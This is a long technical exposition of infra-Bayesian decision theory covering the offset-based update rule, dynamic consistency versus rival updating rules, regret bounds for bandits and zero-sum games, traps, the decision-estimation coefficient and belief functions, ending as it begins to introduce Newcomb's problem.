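Conditioning each distribution separately also loses information about how likely each one made the observation. Suppose distribution A gives an observation probability 0.5 and distribution B gives it 0.01. After conditioning, Murphy can choose either one as freely as before, although the observation favours A by 50 to 1.

If each distribution were restricted to the observed event without being scaled back up, Murphy would always pick B, the distribution that made the observation unlikely. A would keep a mass of 0.5 and B a mass of 0.01, so a reward of r after the observation would be worth 0.5r under A and 0.01r under B.

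The offsets correct this. If the agent's plan would have earned 0.8 had the observation not occurred, A gets an offset of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and B gets 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792. The values become 0.4 + 0.5r for A and 0.792 + 0.01r for B, so A is worse for every r below 0.8.

In general, let Z be the observed event and let g be the reward that the agent's plan earns outside Z. The infra-Bayesian update turns each pair (m, b) into

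(m restricted to Z, b + the integral of g over the complement of Z with respect to m).

The new pair gives a reward function f on Z exactly the value that the old pair gave to the complete plan, which earns f on Z and g elsewhere. Write E(f; g) for the lower expectation of this complete plan before the update. Normalisation then gives the updated lower expectation

E(f | Z, g) = [E(f; g) − E(0; g)] / [E(1; g) − E(0; g)].

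*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* codes the same rule for problems with finitely many outcomes.

The duality theorem requires continuous rewards, and joining f to g could create a jump. This doesn't happen when Z is the event that a given history has occurred, because that event is a cylinder set, which is both open and closed. For noisy evidence, Kosoy and Appel use a continuous function ℓ that gives the probability of the observation at each point, and replace the joined reward with ℓf + (1 − ℓ)g. With g held fixed, updating on one event and then on another gives the same result as updating on their intersection, so an agent can update at every step of a history.

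In the urn, yellow pays 1, so the offset is simply y. The table follows three of the possible urns through the update.

| Yellow balls | Mass on red | Mass on black | Offset | Value of betting on black | Value of betting on red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 30 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 60 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

The lowest offset is 0, so E(0) = 0. The two masses and the offset add up to 1 in every row, so E(1) = 1. Normalisation therefore changes nothing, so black still has value 2/3 and red 1/3, and the agent carries out its plan.

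The formula makes dynamic consistency easy to prove. Let f and f′ be the rewards of two ways of continuing after Z, with the same g elsewhere. Updating subtracts the same number from E(f; g) and E(f′; g), then divides both results by the same positive number. So f has the higher updated value exactly when E(f; g) > E(f′; g), which means the agent preferred the complete plan containing f before the update. The proof assumes that the divisor isn't zero, because normalisation would fail if it were.

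For a single probability distribution μ, the expected reward outside Z is the same in E(f; g), E(0; g) and E(1; g), so it cancels in both differences. This leaves the integral of f over Z divided by μ(Z), which is Bayes' rule. A Bayesian can therefore ignore the excluded branches. With several distributions, Murphy may use a different one in each of the three terms, and then the cancellation fails.

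### What the update depends on

The drawback of consistency is that evidence alone no longer determines what the agent believes. With the same urn and the same announcement, "not yellow", the agent's beliefs depend on what yellow pays. If yellow pays 1, Murphy wants as few yellow balls as possible, so the agent values every reward as if the urn held 30 red balls and 60 black ones. If yellow pays 0, Murphy wants as many yellow balls as possible, so the agent acts as if the ball were certainly red.

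This can produce strange choices. Suppose yellow pays 0 and, after learning "not yellow", the agent may take a sure 0.9 instead of betting on red. Evaluated before the draw, the sure option guarantees an expected payoff of only 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3, because 60 of the balls may be yellow, while betting on red guarantees 1/3. The updated agent therefore turns down 0.9 for a bet that wins only one time in three if the urn has no yellow balls. An agent that conditioned each distribution would take the 0.9, which many people would find more sensible once they knew the ball wasn't yellow.

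The plan also affects how the agent learns which hypothesis to trust. Kosoy and Appel prove an analogue of Bayes' theorem for a prior over infradistributions. The agent updates each hypothesis separately, multiplies its prior weight by its own E(1; g) − E(0; g), which measures how much is at stake after the observation, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose the hypotheses are Ellsberg's urn and an urn with 30 balls of each colour, each with prior weight 1/2. If yellow pays 1, the stakes are 1 and 2/3, so hearing "not yellow" raises the weight of Ellsberg's urn to 3/5. If yellow pays 0, the stakes are 1/3 and 2/3, so hearing "not yellow" lowers it to 1/3. These weights measure how much each hypothesis should count in the agent's decisions and are not degrees of belief.

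To compute g, the agent has to know what it would have done on branches that never happened. If that plan is bad, staying consistent with it is of little use, as Walley's coins show. Suppose that after seeing the first toss, the agent can either take a sure 0.4 or bet on the second toss landing heads, for a reward of 1. Betting after both results is worth 0.5, and taking 0.4 after both is worth 0.4. Betting after only one result is worth 0.2, since Murphy can make the second toss land tails exactly when the agent bets. After updating, the agent bets if g comes from the plan of always betting, but if g comes from the plan of always taking 0.4, it takes 0.4 and never discovers the better plan. The agent must still compare complete plans at some point, which the update rule doesn't do.

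A reader of the 2020 posts questioned whether an agent should keep to the plan it made before seeing the evidence. In the reader's example, the agent sees a fair coin and names a side. In one environment, it gets 1 for naming the side that the coin shows and 0 otherwise. In the other, it gets 0.5 if the coin shows tails, whatever it says. If the coin shows heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0.1 for saying "heads". Always saying "tails" earns an average of 0.5 and 0.75 in the two environments, while matching the coin earns 1 and 0.3, so always saying "tails" is the better plan under maximin. But once the coin has landed heads, saying "heads" guarantees 0.1 and saying "tails" guarantees 0, so the agent could improve its worst case by switching.

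Kosoy answered that one could equally ask why a Bayesian should derive its beliefs from its earlier ones by Bayes' rule. Dynamic consistency describes what happens if the earlier self can enforce its opinions. It also suits learning theory, because regret bounds measure an algorithm's performance from the standpoint of the prior. She allowed that the earlier self sometimes has reason to trust the later self's judgement over its own, for example when the agent has since run a relevant computation.

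This defence is reasonable for an algorithm designer, who chooses before the run begins and wants a guarantee for all of it. It is weaker for an agent that is already partway through a problem and never chose a plan. The same dependence on other branches matters in Newcomb-like problems, where a predictor may reward the agent on one branch for what it would do on another.

### Rival rules

Walley's generalised Bayes rule supports separate conditioning. It considers a bet in which the agent pays c for a gamble f and gets its money back if Z does not happen. The value of f after observing Z is the c at which this bet has a lower expectation of 0. When every distribution gives Z a positive probability and the set is compact, this c is the lowest conditional expectation of f. For the urn it gives 1/3 for red and 0 for black, as before. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014) reports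 Walley's result that, in a sense, conditioning is the only coherent update rule. The results of separate conditioning don't depend on the agent's plans or on what it would have earned if Z had not happened, so agents with different goals can share them.

The generalised Bayes rule assigns f the value c at which the agent, before observing anything, is indifferent between a sure c and a plan that earns f on Z and c elsewhere. The rule therefore compares f with a sure reward as the agent would have beforehand if g, the reward on the excluded branches, were equal to that sure reward. In the urn example g is 1, which is more than either bet is worth, so the comparison is incorrect.

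*Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* traces the disagreement to when Murphy chooses a distribution. If he chooses after the observation, conditioning every distribution in the set is minimax optimal. If he chooses before it, conditioning may not be optimal, and the best rule can even ignore the observation, as it does for an agent that always bets on Walley's second coin. Ellsberg's urn was filled before the draw, which favours the infra-Bayesian treatment there. But an agent has reason to condition if it wants a guarantee for its current situation, whatever the urn contains.

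Gilboa and Schmeidler (1991), in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, axiomatise rules that use likelihood. Maximum likelihood updating keeps only the distributions that gave the observation its highest probability, and conditions them on it. For the urn, it keeps only the distribution with no yellow balls, which made "not yellow" certain. Black is then worth 2/3 and red 1/3, the same values that the infra-Bayesian rule gives when yellow pays 1. But maximum likelihood also gives those values when yellow pays 0, and in that case they reverse the plan to bet on red. The rule is attractive because it lets evidence eliminate hypotheses without reference to rewards. Kosoy credits Gilboa and Schmeidler's work with an update rule equivalent to her own, expressed through preferences over actions instead of a-measures.

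Economists have also restored consistency by changing the credal set. In *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, Epstein and Schneider (2002) require the agent to ignore excluded branches and to have maximin preferences at every stage. Under their axioms, such an agent is dynamically consistent if and only if it conditions each distribution separately and its credal set is rectangular. A rectangular set contains every distribution formed by combining a distribution over the next observation with conditional distributions for what follows, even when these come from different members of the set.

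The set for Ellsberg's urn isn't rectangular when the agent first learns whether the ball is yellow. To make it rectangular, we have to let the probability of yellow and the probability of black given "not yellow" vary independently, each between 0 and 2/3. The enlarged set allows any probability of red from 1/9 to 1, which discards the agent's knowledge that it is 1/3. Discarding this knowledge makes the agent consistent. Planning to bet on black is now worth 0 and planning to bet on red is worth 1/3, so the agent plans to bet on red and does so.

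Whether the set is rectangular also depends on the order in which the agent receives information. If the agent first learned whether the ball was red, the original set would already be rectangular, because the probability of red is fixed and the split between black and yellow is unconstrained.

Rectangular sets suit problems in which each step has a separate source of ambiguity. The agent can then plan backwards from the last step, without storing offsets or remembering its plans for other branches. Epstein and Schneider accept that dynamic consistency may be limiting, but argue that dropping it requires a further theory of how the agent's earlier and later selves settle their conflicts. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) also treats consistency as part of rationality and revises the agent's beliefs to obtain a rectangular set. In *Dynamic Consistency and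 Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (2022), Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko find a similar condition for a model of ambiguity that doesn't use maximin.

Hanany and Klibanoff keep the original credal set and Ellsberg's choices. Their agent conditions only some of its distributions, selected according to the options and the plan it chose. In the urn, if yellow pays 1, the agent could keep the distributions with at most 30 yellow balls, so that black is at least as likely as red after the announcement. If yellow pays 0, the agent could keep those with at least 30 yellow balls.

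With only the two bets available, the agent could always keep just the urn with 30 yellow balls, which makes the bets equally good. Hanany and Klibanoff rule this out by adding a third option, a sure 0.6 that the agent may take after "not yellow". Both original plans remain optimal. To prefer black to the sure reward when yellow pays 1, the agent must keep only urns with at most 15 yellow balls. To prefer red to the sure reward when yellow pays 0, it must keep only urns with at least 40, so no single updated set works for both cases.

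Their rule has the advantage of keeping beliefs as ordinary credal sets, and *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom, 2011) gives algorithms for it. But it guarantees less than the infra-Bayesian rule. The chosen plan stays optimal among plans with the same rewards outside Z, but the agent's ranking of the other plans may change. Hanany and Klibanoff found that many stronger requirements cannot be met if the updated agent must still have maximin preferences over a credal set. The infra-Bayesian rule can preserve the whole ranking because an updated infradistribution need not be a credal set.

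Hill (2020) argues that these compromises are unnecessary because economists have formalised dynamic consistency wrongly. Under a better formalisation, he says, it does not conflict with ambiguity aversion.

Kosoy doubts that a learning agent needs an exact update rule. She thinks good learning algorithms matter more in practice, and suspects that in some environments an agent could forget everything except its current state without doing much worse.

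## Regret bounds in classical bandits and reinforcement learning

A regret bound is a guaranteed upper limit on a learning algorithm's regret. An algorithm can have such a bound even if it never updates a belief exactly. The infra-Bayesian bounds extend older results about bandits, which are problems where an agent repeatedly chooses among options called arms.

### Stochastic bandits

In the finite stochastic bandit, the agent pulls one of K arms in each of N rounds. Every arm has a fixed reward distribution, and the agent sees only the reward of the arm it pulls. The bounds below are for undiscounted rewards between −1 and +1. Regret is N times the best arm's mean reward, minus the agent's expected total reward.

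If a token from the earlier two-lever machine counts as +1 and nothing counts as −1, the left lever has mean 0.8 and the right lever has mean 0. An agent that always pulls the lever with the better average so far can get stuck on the right lever. With probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, the left lever fails on its first pull and the right lever succeeds on its first. The left lever's average is then −1, and the right lever's average always stays above −1 because of its first success. The agent therefore pulls right forever and earns 0.8 less per round, on average, than it would by pulling left.

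The upper-confidence-bound algorithm (UCB) avoids this by adding a bonus to averages that rest on few pulls:

1. Pull every arm once.
2. Give each arm the index (average reward so far) + 2√(ln N / t), where t is the number of times the agent has pulled it.
3. Pull the arm with the highest index, update its average and its count, and return to step 2.

With N = 1,000,000, the bonus is 0.74 after 100 pulls and 0.07 after 10,000. An arm that has averaged 0.1 over 100 pulls has an index of 0.84, and an arm that has averaged 0.5 over 10,000 pulls has an index of 0.57, so UCB ranks the first arm higher.

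The proof that this works starts with concentration, the tendency of averages to stay near their means. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of t rewards exceeds the arm's true mean by more than 2√(ln N / t) with probability at most 1/N², and the same bound holds for falling below the mean by that much. Summing over K arms, N possible counts and both directions gives a probability of at most 2K/N that any average is ever that far from its mean. Regret can't exceed 2N, so these cases add at most 4K to the expected regret.

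In all other cases the indices are optimistic, meaning that every arm's index is at least its true mean. The highest index is therefore at least the best arm's mean. After t pulls, an arm whose mean is Δ below the best has an index of at most its own mean plus 4√(ln N / t). UCB therefore pulls it again only if Δ ≤ 4√(ln N / t), which means t ≤ 16 ln N / Δ². Each pull adds Δ to the regret, so the arm adds about 16 ln N / Δ in total.

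This looks bad when Δ is tiny, but pulling an arm that is almost the best does little harm. Pick a threshold δ. Arms with gaps below δ cost at most δN between them, and the others cost at most 16K ln N / δ. The sum is smallest at δ = 4√(K ln N / N), where it equals 8√(KN ln N). Up to a small additive term, this is the bound that Kosoy states in her thesis:

regret of UCB ≤ 8√(KN ln N) + 3K, in every environment.

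She also states a lower bound, that every policy has regret of at least √(KN)/10 in some environment. Identifying an arm that is better than the rest by δ takes about 1/δ² pulls of each arm, or K/δ² rounds in total. If δ is about √(K/N), this is about N rounds, so the agent doesn't have time to find the better arm and its regret is about δN = √(KN).

For K = 10 and N = 1,000,000, the upper bound is about 94,000 and the lower bound about 316. The upper bound is useful at this N, where it averages 0.094 a round, but with ten arms it guarantees nothing before about round 1,160, because until then it exceeds the largest possible loss of 2N. The two bounds differ by a factor of nearly 300. The √(ln N) term contributes a factor of 3.7, which a modified algorithm removes, so √(KN) is the right rate up to a constant factor.

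If the best arm's mean is at least g above the mean of every arm that isn't also best, the count of pulls gives a logarithmic bound:

regret of UCB ≤ 16K ln N / g + 3K.

On the two-lever machine, g = 0.8, and the logarithmic bound for a million rounds is about 559, or 280 tokens out of an expected 900,000. The general bound is about 42,000. With ten arms and a million rounds, the logarithmic bound is smaller when g is above roughly 0.024. It doesn't contradict the lower bound, because it applies to an environment that stays fixed as N grows, while the lower bound uses a hard environment whose gap shrinks as N grows.

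### Linear bandits and the confidence ellipsoid

Both bounds grow with the number of arms, so they give no guarantee for a continuum of arms, such as all possible doses of a drug. Learning is still possible if one arm's reward carries information about the others. In a linear bandit, a vector x of D features describes each arm, and the mean reward of x is the inner product x·θ for an unknown vector θ.

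The agent estimates θ by least squares and keeps a matrix X, the sum of xxᵀ over the arms it has pulled plus a starting term. Its confidence set is the ellipsoid of all θ with

(θ − θ̂)ᵀ X (θ − θ̂) ≤ β,

where θ̂ is the estimate and β sets the confidence level. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions that the agent has tried often and long in the others. Confidence Ball, an algorithm of Dani, Hayes and Kakade, pulls the arm with the highest reward under any θ in the ellipsoid. That reward is x·θ̂ + √(β xᵀX⁻¹x), again an estimate plus a bonus.

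For example, let θ̂ = (0.5, 0.3), let X be diagonal with entries 10,000 and 100, and let β = 4, which is far smaller than the algorithm's own value but keeps the numbers simple. Arm (1, 0) gets 0.5 + 0.02 = 0.52, arm (0, 1) gets 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, and arm (0.8, 0.6) gets 0.58 + 0.12 = 0.70. The algorithm therefore pulls arm (0.8, 0.6), even if it has never pulled it before.

Kosoy quotes an upper bound of D√(3072 N (ln N)³) + 2 for this algorithm, and a lower bound of order D√N. The number of arms no longer appears in either. The upper bound describes how regret grows with N, but its constants are too large for it to be a useful guarantee at a million rounds. With D = 2 it gives about 5.7 million, when the agent can't lose more than 2 million.

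A gap also helps here if the arms fill a polytope. Some corner is then best, every other corner is either equally good or worse by at least the gap g, and regret is at most of order D²(ln N)³/g. A disc has no such gap, because arms on its edge can be worse than the best one by arbitrarily small amounts.

### Adversarial bandits

In both settings an arm's mean reward never changes. In an adversarial bandit, the rewards of all arms can change from round to round in any way that depends on the past but not on the arm the agent is about to pull. No algorithm can compete with the best arm of each round, so the benchmark is the single arm with the highest total reward over the sequence of rewards that occurred.

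Against an adversary, the agent has to randomise. If it used UCB, the adversary could compute its next pull and give that arm −1 and the other arm +1. After N rounds the agent would have −N. The two arms' rewards cancel in every round, so one arm has a total of at least 0, and regret is at least N. With randomisation, the best achievable regret is of order √(KN), the same as for stochastic bandits, but there is no logarithmic bound for a fixed gap. Kosoy quotes a bound of order D√(N ln N) for the case where each round's reward is linear in the arm's features. With its constants, this bound is about 26,700 for D = 2 and a million rounds. The stochastic formula gives a much larger figure because it has larger constants and an extra factor of ln N, which is about 14 here.

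The benchmark has a weakness when rewards depend on the agent's earlier actions. Suppose the agent plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma against an opponent who copies its previous move. The agent gets 0.5 if both cooperate, −0.5 if both defect, 1 if it alone defects and −1 if it alone cooperates. An agent that always cooperates gets 0.5 a round, but its regret grows by 0.5 a round because defecting against the same opponent moves would have earned 1. An agent that always defects gets −0.5 a round after the first and has no regret. The regret calculation holds the opponent's moves fixed, even though they would have changed if the agent had played differently.

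### Zero-sum games with bandit feedback

A third benchmark comes from game theory. The agent has K actions and an opponent has M, and an unknown matrix gives the agent's mean reward for each pair of actions. After every round the agent sees the opponent's action and a noisy reward. The benchmark is the value of the game, which is the highest expected reward the agent could guarantee against any opponent if it knew the matrix. This setting is the closest to infra-Bayesianism, with the opponent playing the role of Murphy.

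*Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (Yılmaz and Dimitrakakis, 2025) defines both Nash regret, the shortfall from the game's value, and external regret, the shortfall from the best fixed action in hindsight. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock in all N rounds. An agent that picks its moves uniformly at random has an expected Nash regret of 0, since the value of the game is 0, but an expected external regret of N, since paper would have won every round. External regret is never smaller than Nash regret, because some action earns at least the game's value against the opponent's average play. The bound of order √(KN) on an adversarial bandit algorithm's external regret therefore also applies to its Nash regret, however many actions the opponent has.

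O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband extended UCB to games. Their algorithm adds a bonus to every entry of the estimated matrix and plays the maximin strategy for the resulting matrix. Its regret bound is 4√(KMN ln(2KMN²)) + 2, which is worse than the adversarial bound when M is large. According to Kosoy, they found the algorithm better in practice in many situations but had no theorem explaining why.

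For some games, the regret of such an algorithm grows like √N even though the game never changes. In a game like matching pennies, the agent has to play its actions in exactly the right proportions. If its estimates are off by ε, so are the proportions, and an opponent can make it lose an amount proportional to ε in every round. After t rounds ε is about 1/√t, so the losses over N rounds add up to about √N. According to *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026), Maiti and colleagues proved in 2025 that both the game version of UCB and playing the estimated equilibrium can have regret that grows this fast on fixed games with two actions per player. They also found an algorithm with regret of order (ln N)² for games of this size.

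Zhang extends this to every finite game. The opponent can exploit an error only by favouring some of its actions, which the agent can see. The algorithm keeps a reference strategy near the estimated equilibrium and shifts it a little after each observed action, so that an opponent who keeps favouring one action gives the agent more than the game's value. This surplus offsets the losses from estimation errors. If the agent sees only its own rewards and not the opponent's actions, regret of order √N is unavoidable even within a fixed finite family of two-by-two games.

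The bound in Zhang's theorem is C(ln N + 1)², where C depends on the payoff matrix. No single C works for all matrices, because a stochastic bandit is a game in which the opponent has only one action, and the √(KN)/10 lower bound applies to such games. The theorem therefore gives little information about regret in a game that the agent plays for only a limited time.

Yılmaz and Dimitrakakis make the problem easier by letting one algorithm control both players and assuming that the equilibrium is pure, so each player has a single best action. Their algorithm eliminates pairs of actions that can't be an equilibrium and has regret of order ln(NΔ²)/Δ, where Δ is a gap between action pairs. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (2025) instead studies players who learn separately, and relates their average regret to how fast their average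 strategies approach an equilibrium.

| Setting | Assumption about the world | Benchmark | Best known order of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic bandit | Each arm has a fixed reward distribution | Mean reward of the best arm | √(KN), or ln N for a fixed gap |
| Stochastic linear bandit | Mean reward is a fixed linear function of D features | Mean reward of the best arm | D√N up to logarithms |
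| Adversarial bandit | Rewards may change every round, but can't depend on the current pull | Best single arm on the rewards that occurred | √(KN) |
| Adversarial linear bandit | As above, and each round's reward is linear in the features | Best single arm on the rewards that occurred | D√N up to logarithms |
| Zero-sum game | The payoff matrix is fixed and the opponent is free | Value of the game | √(KN), or (ln N)² for a fixed game with observed actions |

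Kosoy gives a city's traffic lights as an example of a problem that fits none of the bandit rows. Traffic varies with unpredictable events, so the rewards have no fixed distribution. A small change in timing may also change traffic abruptly, so the rewards aren't linear in the settings either. Imprecise bandits have the same benchmark as the last row, but the opponent's options can depend on the arm.

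### Traps and learnability

In reinforcement learning, an action can affect all later rewards. Regret compares the agent with the best policy, including how the environment would have reacted to that policy. This definition therefore handles the copying opponent correctly. It again uses discounted rewards between 0 and 1, so regret is also between 0 and 1.

Suppose an agent must choose between two doors and can never go back through the one it opens. In environment L, the left door leads to reward 1 at every step and the right door to reward 0. In environment R, the rewards are swapped. A policy that opens the left door with probability p has regret 1 − p in L and p in R. These sum to 1 for every discount factor, so the regret is at least 1/2 in one of the environments. Opening the wrong door is a trap, an action after which regret stays bounded away from zero however close the discount factor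 is to 1.

A class of environments is learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each discount factor γ, whose regret tends to 0 in every environment of the class as γ approaches 1. The classes {L} and {R} are each learnable, but {L, R} is not. If the doors stayed unlocked, the agent could try one and switch after a single step, so its regret would be at most 1 − γ and {L, R} would be learnable.

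Learnability describes regret only in the limit γ → 1. If the wrong door locks for 1,000 steps, a wrong guess incurs regret 1 − γ¹⁰⁰⁰. This tends to 0, so the class is learnable, but the regret is above 0.9999 at γ = 0.99 and falls to about 0.001 only at γ = 0.999999.

Every class of bandits is learnable, according to *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*. The agent can learn a finite class by pulling the arm with the best average and exploring the others less and less often. A countable class is learnable whenever all its finite subsets are, because the agent can take more of the class into account as γ approaches 1. A much broader learnable family in the same essay consists of environments with finitely many hidden states, where no mistake is permanent because the agent can always get from any state to any other.

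If a class is countable and the prior gives every environment a positive weight, a family of policies learns the class exactly when its Bayesian regret, the average under the prior, tends to 0. Vanishing Bayesian regret implies learning because regret in each environment is at most the Bayesian regret divided by that environment's weight. Conversely, if the family learns the class, its regret tends to 0 on any finite set of environments. For any ε > 0, some finite set carries all but ε of the weight, and the remaining environments add at most ε to the Bayesian regret because regret never exceeds 1. Bayes-optimal policies therefore learn every learnable countable class, as *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* concludes.

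A bound on Bayesian regret is weak for environments with low prior probability. A Bayesian regret of 0.0005 allows a regret of 0.5 in an environment with prior probability 0.001. If the class is uncountable and no single environment has positive prior probability, the bound allows maximal regret in any one of them.

With traps, a Bayes-optimal policy still exists, but it may lead the agent into one. If the prior gives L probability 0.9, the agent opens the left door. Its Bayesian regret is 0.1, but its regret in R is 1. Neither the classical theory nor infra-Bayesianism has a good account of what an agent should do when its hypotheses contain traps. This seriously limits both theories, since many real-world actions are irreversible.

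All of these guarantees also require the true environment to be in the class. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example of how a policy can fail when it isn't. One action always earns 1 and another always earns 0. The policy plays the bad action while the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, …, and switches permanently to the good action at the first deviation. In any bandit, the alternation breaks after at most about 2.2 bad actions on average, so the policy learns the whole class of bandits. In an environment whose observations alternate forever, the policy never switches and earns nothing.

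Adding the alternating environment to the class doesn't remove the problem. Even in the essay's larger family of environments with finitely many hidden states, it recurs with the sequence that is 1 exactly at the square-free numbers. Every environment in that family gives this simple pattern a vanishing probability, so a policy can learn the family and still fail whenever the pattern appears. Nobody would design such a policy on purpose, but a low regret bound alone doesn't exclude it.

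### The decision-estimation coefficient

Each bound so far needed its own algorithm and proof. Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, introduced one quantity that gives both upper and lower bounds for a wide range of problems. In each round the learner makes a decision π, then receives a reward between 0 and 1 and possibly a further observation. The decision can be an arm or a policy for an episode of reinforcement learning. An unknown model from a class 𝓜 determines the joint distribution of the reward and any observation for each decision.

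Write f_M(π) for the mean reward of π under model M and π_M for the best decision under M. The decision-estimation coefficient of 𝓜 relative to a reference model M̄ is

dec(𝓜, M̄) = min over p, max over M in 𝓜, of E_{π∼p}[ f_M(π_M) − f_M(π) − η·D²(M(π), M̄(π)) ].

Here p is a distribution over decisions and η > 0 is the weight on D². This weight is usually written γ, but γ is already the discount factor here. D² is the squared Hellinger distance, the sum of (√P(x) − √Q(x))² over all outcomes x. It is about 0.01 between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6, and the reciprocal, about 100, is roughly the number of flips needed to begin telling them apart.

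The formula describes a game in which the learner, believing the model is M̄, picks p, and an opponent then picks the true model M. The opponent's score is the learner's regret minus η times the amount of evidence that M̄ is wrong. The coefficient is large when, for every p, some model causes high regret but produces little evidence against M̄.

Suppose a bandit has K arms, all with mean 1/2 under M̄. For any p, some arm has probability at most 1/K, and the opponent raises that arm's mean by Δ. The learner's regret is then at least Δ(1 − 1/K), while the opponent's penalty is only about ηΔ²/K. The opponent's best choice is Δ = (K − 1)/(2η), which makes the regret minus the penalty about K/(4η) when K is large. The coefficient itself is also of order K/η. If the learner saw the rewards of all arms after each pull, the penalty would be the full ηΔ², and the coefficient would be of order 1/η.

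Differences in mean reward omit much of what a learner can find out. A learner that sees only its total reward in each episode of H steps might need a number of episodes exponential in H, as with a combination lock that opens only after H correct choices. If it also sees the states it passes through, polynomially many episodes in H, the number of states and the number of actions are enough. The Hellinger distance compares distributions over the whole outcome, including these states.

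The matching algorithm, estimation-to-decisions, repeats these steps:

1. Estimate the model from all the data so far.
2. Solve the game with the estimate as M̄, which gives a distribution p.
3. Draw a decision from p and record the outcome.

Its regret bound follows almost directly from the definition. The true model is one of the opponent's options, so the expected regret in a round is at most the coefficient plus η times the squared Hellinger distance between the true model and the estimate, averaged over p. Summing over N rounds gives

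regret ≤ N × (largest coefficient) + η × (total estimation error).

For a finite class, a good estimator keeps the total error near ln |𝓜|. With a coefficient of K/η and a total error of E, the bound is smallest at η = √(KN/E), where it equals 2√(KNE). Estimating every arm's distribution makes E of order K, which gives a bound of order K√N, larger than UCB's for large K. Foster and colleagues also prove that some algorithm has regret of order √(KN ln K), with the logarithm of the number of decisions replacing E, but the proof doesn't construct that algorithm.

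They also show that no algorithm can do much better than the coefficient allows when it is computed over models close to M̄. *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (Foster, Golowich and Han, 2023) removes this restriction with a variant that limits the opponent to models whose average squared distance from M̄ is at most ε². Up to logarithms, regret is at least N times this variant with ε² = 1/N, and at most N times it with ε² = ln |𝓜| / N. The gap between these bounds comes from having to estimate the model. *Evolution of Information in Interactive Decision Making* (2025) points out that in the finite bandit this gap is the logarithmic factor in the number of arms. The gap is larger for linear bandits, where the 2021 lower bound gives only √(DN) but the true rate is D√N.

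The 2021 theory assumes that the model belongs to the class and never changes. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2025), in *Decision Making in Hybrid Environments*, keep the dynamics fixed but let the rewards change arbitrarily, and improve on earlier, pessimistic bounds for this setting. *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* (2025) gives the first regret bounds for such problems when the learner doesn't model the dynamics and sees only the rewards it receives. *Decision Making in Changing Environments* (2025) extends the coefficient to environments that change in other ways. Appel and Kosoy instead adapt it to models that leave the outcome distribution partly unspecified.

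None of these changes removes the problem of traps. In the 2021 framework the environment resets after every episode, so an agent that opens the wrong door loses one episode and opens the other door in the next. Without resets, an agent still has regret of at least 1/2 in one of the two environments.

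## Hypotheses that depend on the policy, and what it takes to learn them

Classical regret compares an agent with the best policy for one true environment. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis allows many environments, and what it guarantees depends on the agent's policy. The theory therefore represents a hypothesis as a function from policies to credal sets.

### Infrakernels and causal laws

A probability kernel assigns a probability distribution over a space Y to each point of a space X. An image classifier is a kernel, because it takes an image and returns a probability for each label. An infrakernel is a continuous map that assigns an infradistribution over Y to each point of X, and a crisp infrakernel assigns credal sets. In Gelb's example, X contains three people and Y is the number of cats a person owns, which can be 0, 1 or 2. William certainly has two cats, so his credal set contains one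 distribution. Carl doesn't have two, so his contains every distribution that assigns probability zero to 2. Nobody knows anything about Amalie's cats, so her credal set contains every distribution.

A crisp causal law is an infrakernel, generated by a set of environments, that maps each policy to a credal set over destinies. A policy's interaction with each environment in the set gives a distribution over destinies, and the policy's credal set is the closed convex hull of these distributions.

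Gelb illustrates this with two actions, a₀ and a₁, and two observations, o₀ and o₁. After a₀, one environment returns o₀ with probability 1/12 and another returns it with probability 1. Under a policy that starts with a₀, the two environments give the one-step histories (a₀o₀, a₀o₁, a₁o₀, a₁o₁) the probabilities (1/12, 11/12, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0). The credal set for the first step is the line segment between these two points, on which the probability of o₀ runs from 1/12 to 1.

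If o₀ earns a reward of 1 and o₁ earns 0, starting with a₀ has a lower expectation of 1/12. If the two environments return o₀ after a₁ with probabilities 1/2 and 1/4, the segment for a₁ runs from 1/4 to 1/2. A maximin agent therefore starts with a₁, even though a₀ might have been certain to succeed.

Different sets of environments can give the same law. Suppose a set contains one environment that always returns o₀ and another that always returns o₁. Adding a third that returns o₀ after a₀ and o₁ after a₁ doesn't change the law, because whatever the agent does, the new environment behaves like one of the old ones. For this reason Diffractor and Vanessa treat the map from policies to sets as the basic object and call it a belief function. In general, a belief function's values are sets of a-measures, and it need not come from a set of environments.

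### Deterministic policies and observed randomness

Policies are again deterministic. To randomise, an agent enters a distribution over its actions into a random number generator in its environment, and the next observation includes the action the generator selects.

Hypotheses now also have to describe the generator, which may be a bad one. Diffractor and Vanessa mention a nanobot too small to hold a good generator, a chip that a magnetic field biases towards 0, and an opponent who can read the distribution the agent entered but not the result. A theory that gave the agent perfect private randomness could not describe the nanobot or the chip.

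### Newcomb's problem and Nirvana

An ordinary environment responds to the agent's past actions, but in some problems the environment responds to what the agent would do. In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Omega, a perfect predictor, has put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if it predicted one-boxing.

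Causal decision theory considers only an action's effects. It recommends two-boxing because the boxes' contents are already fixed and taking both adds $1,000. Evidential decision theory recommends one-boxing because that choice is evidence that the opaque box is full.

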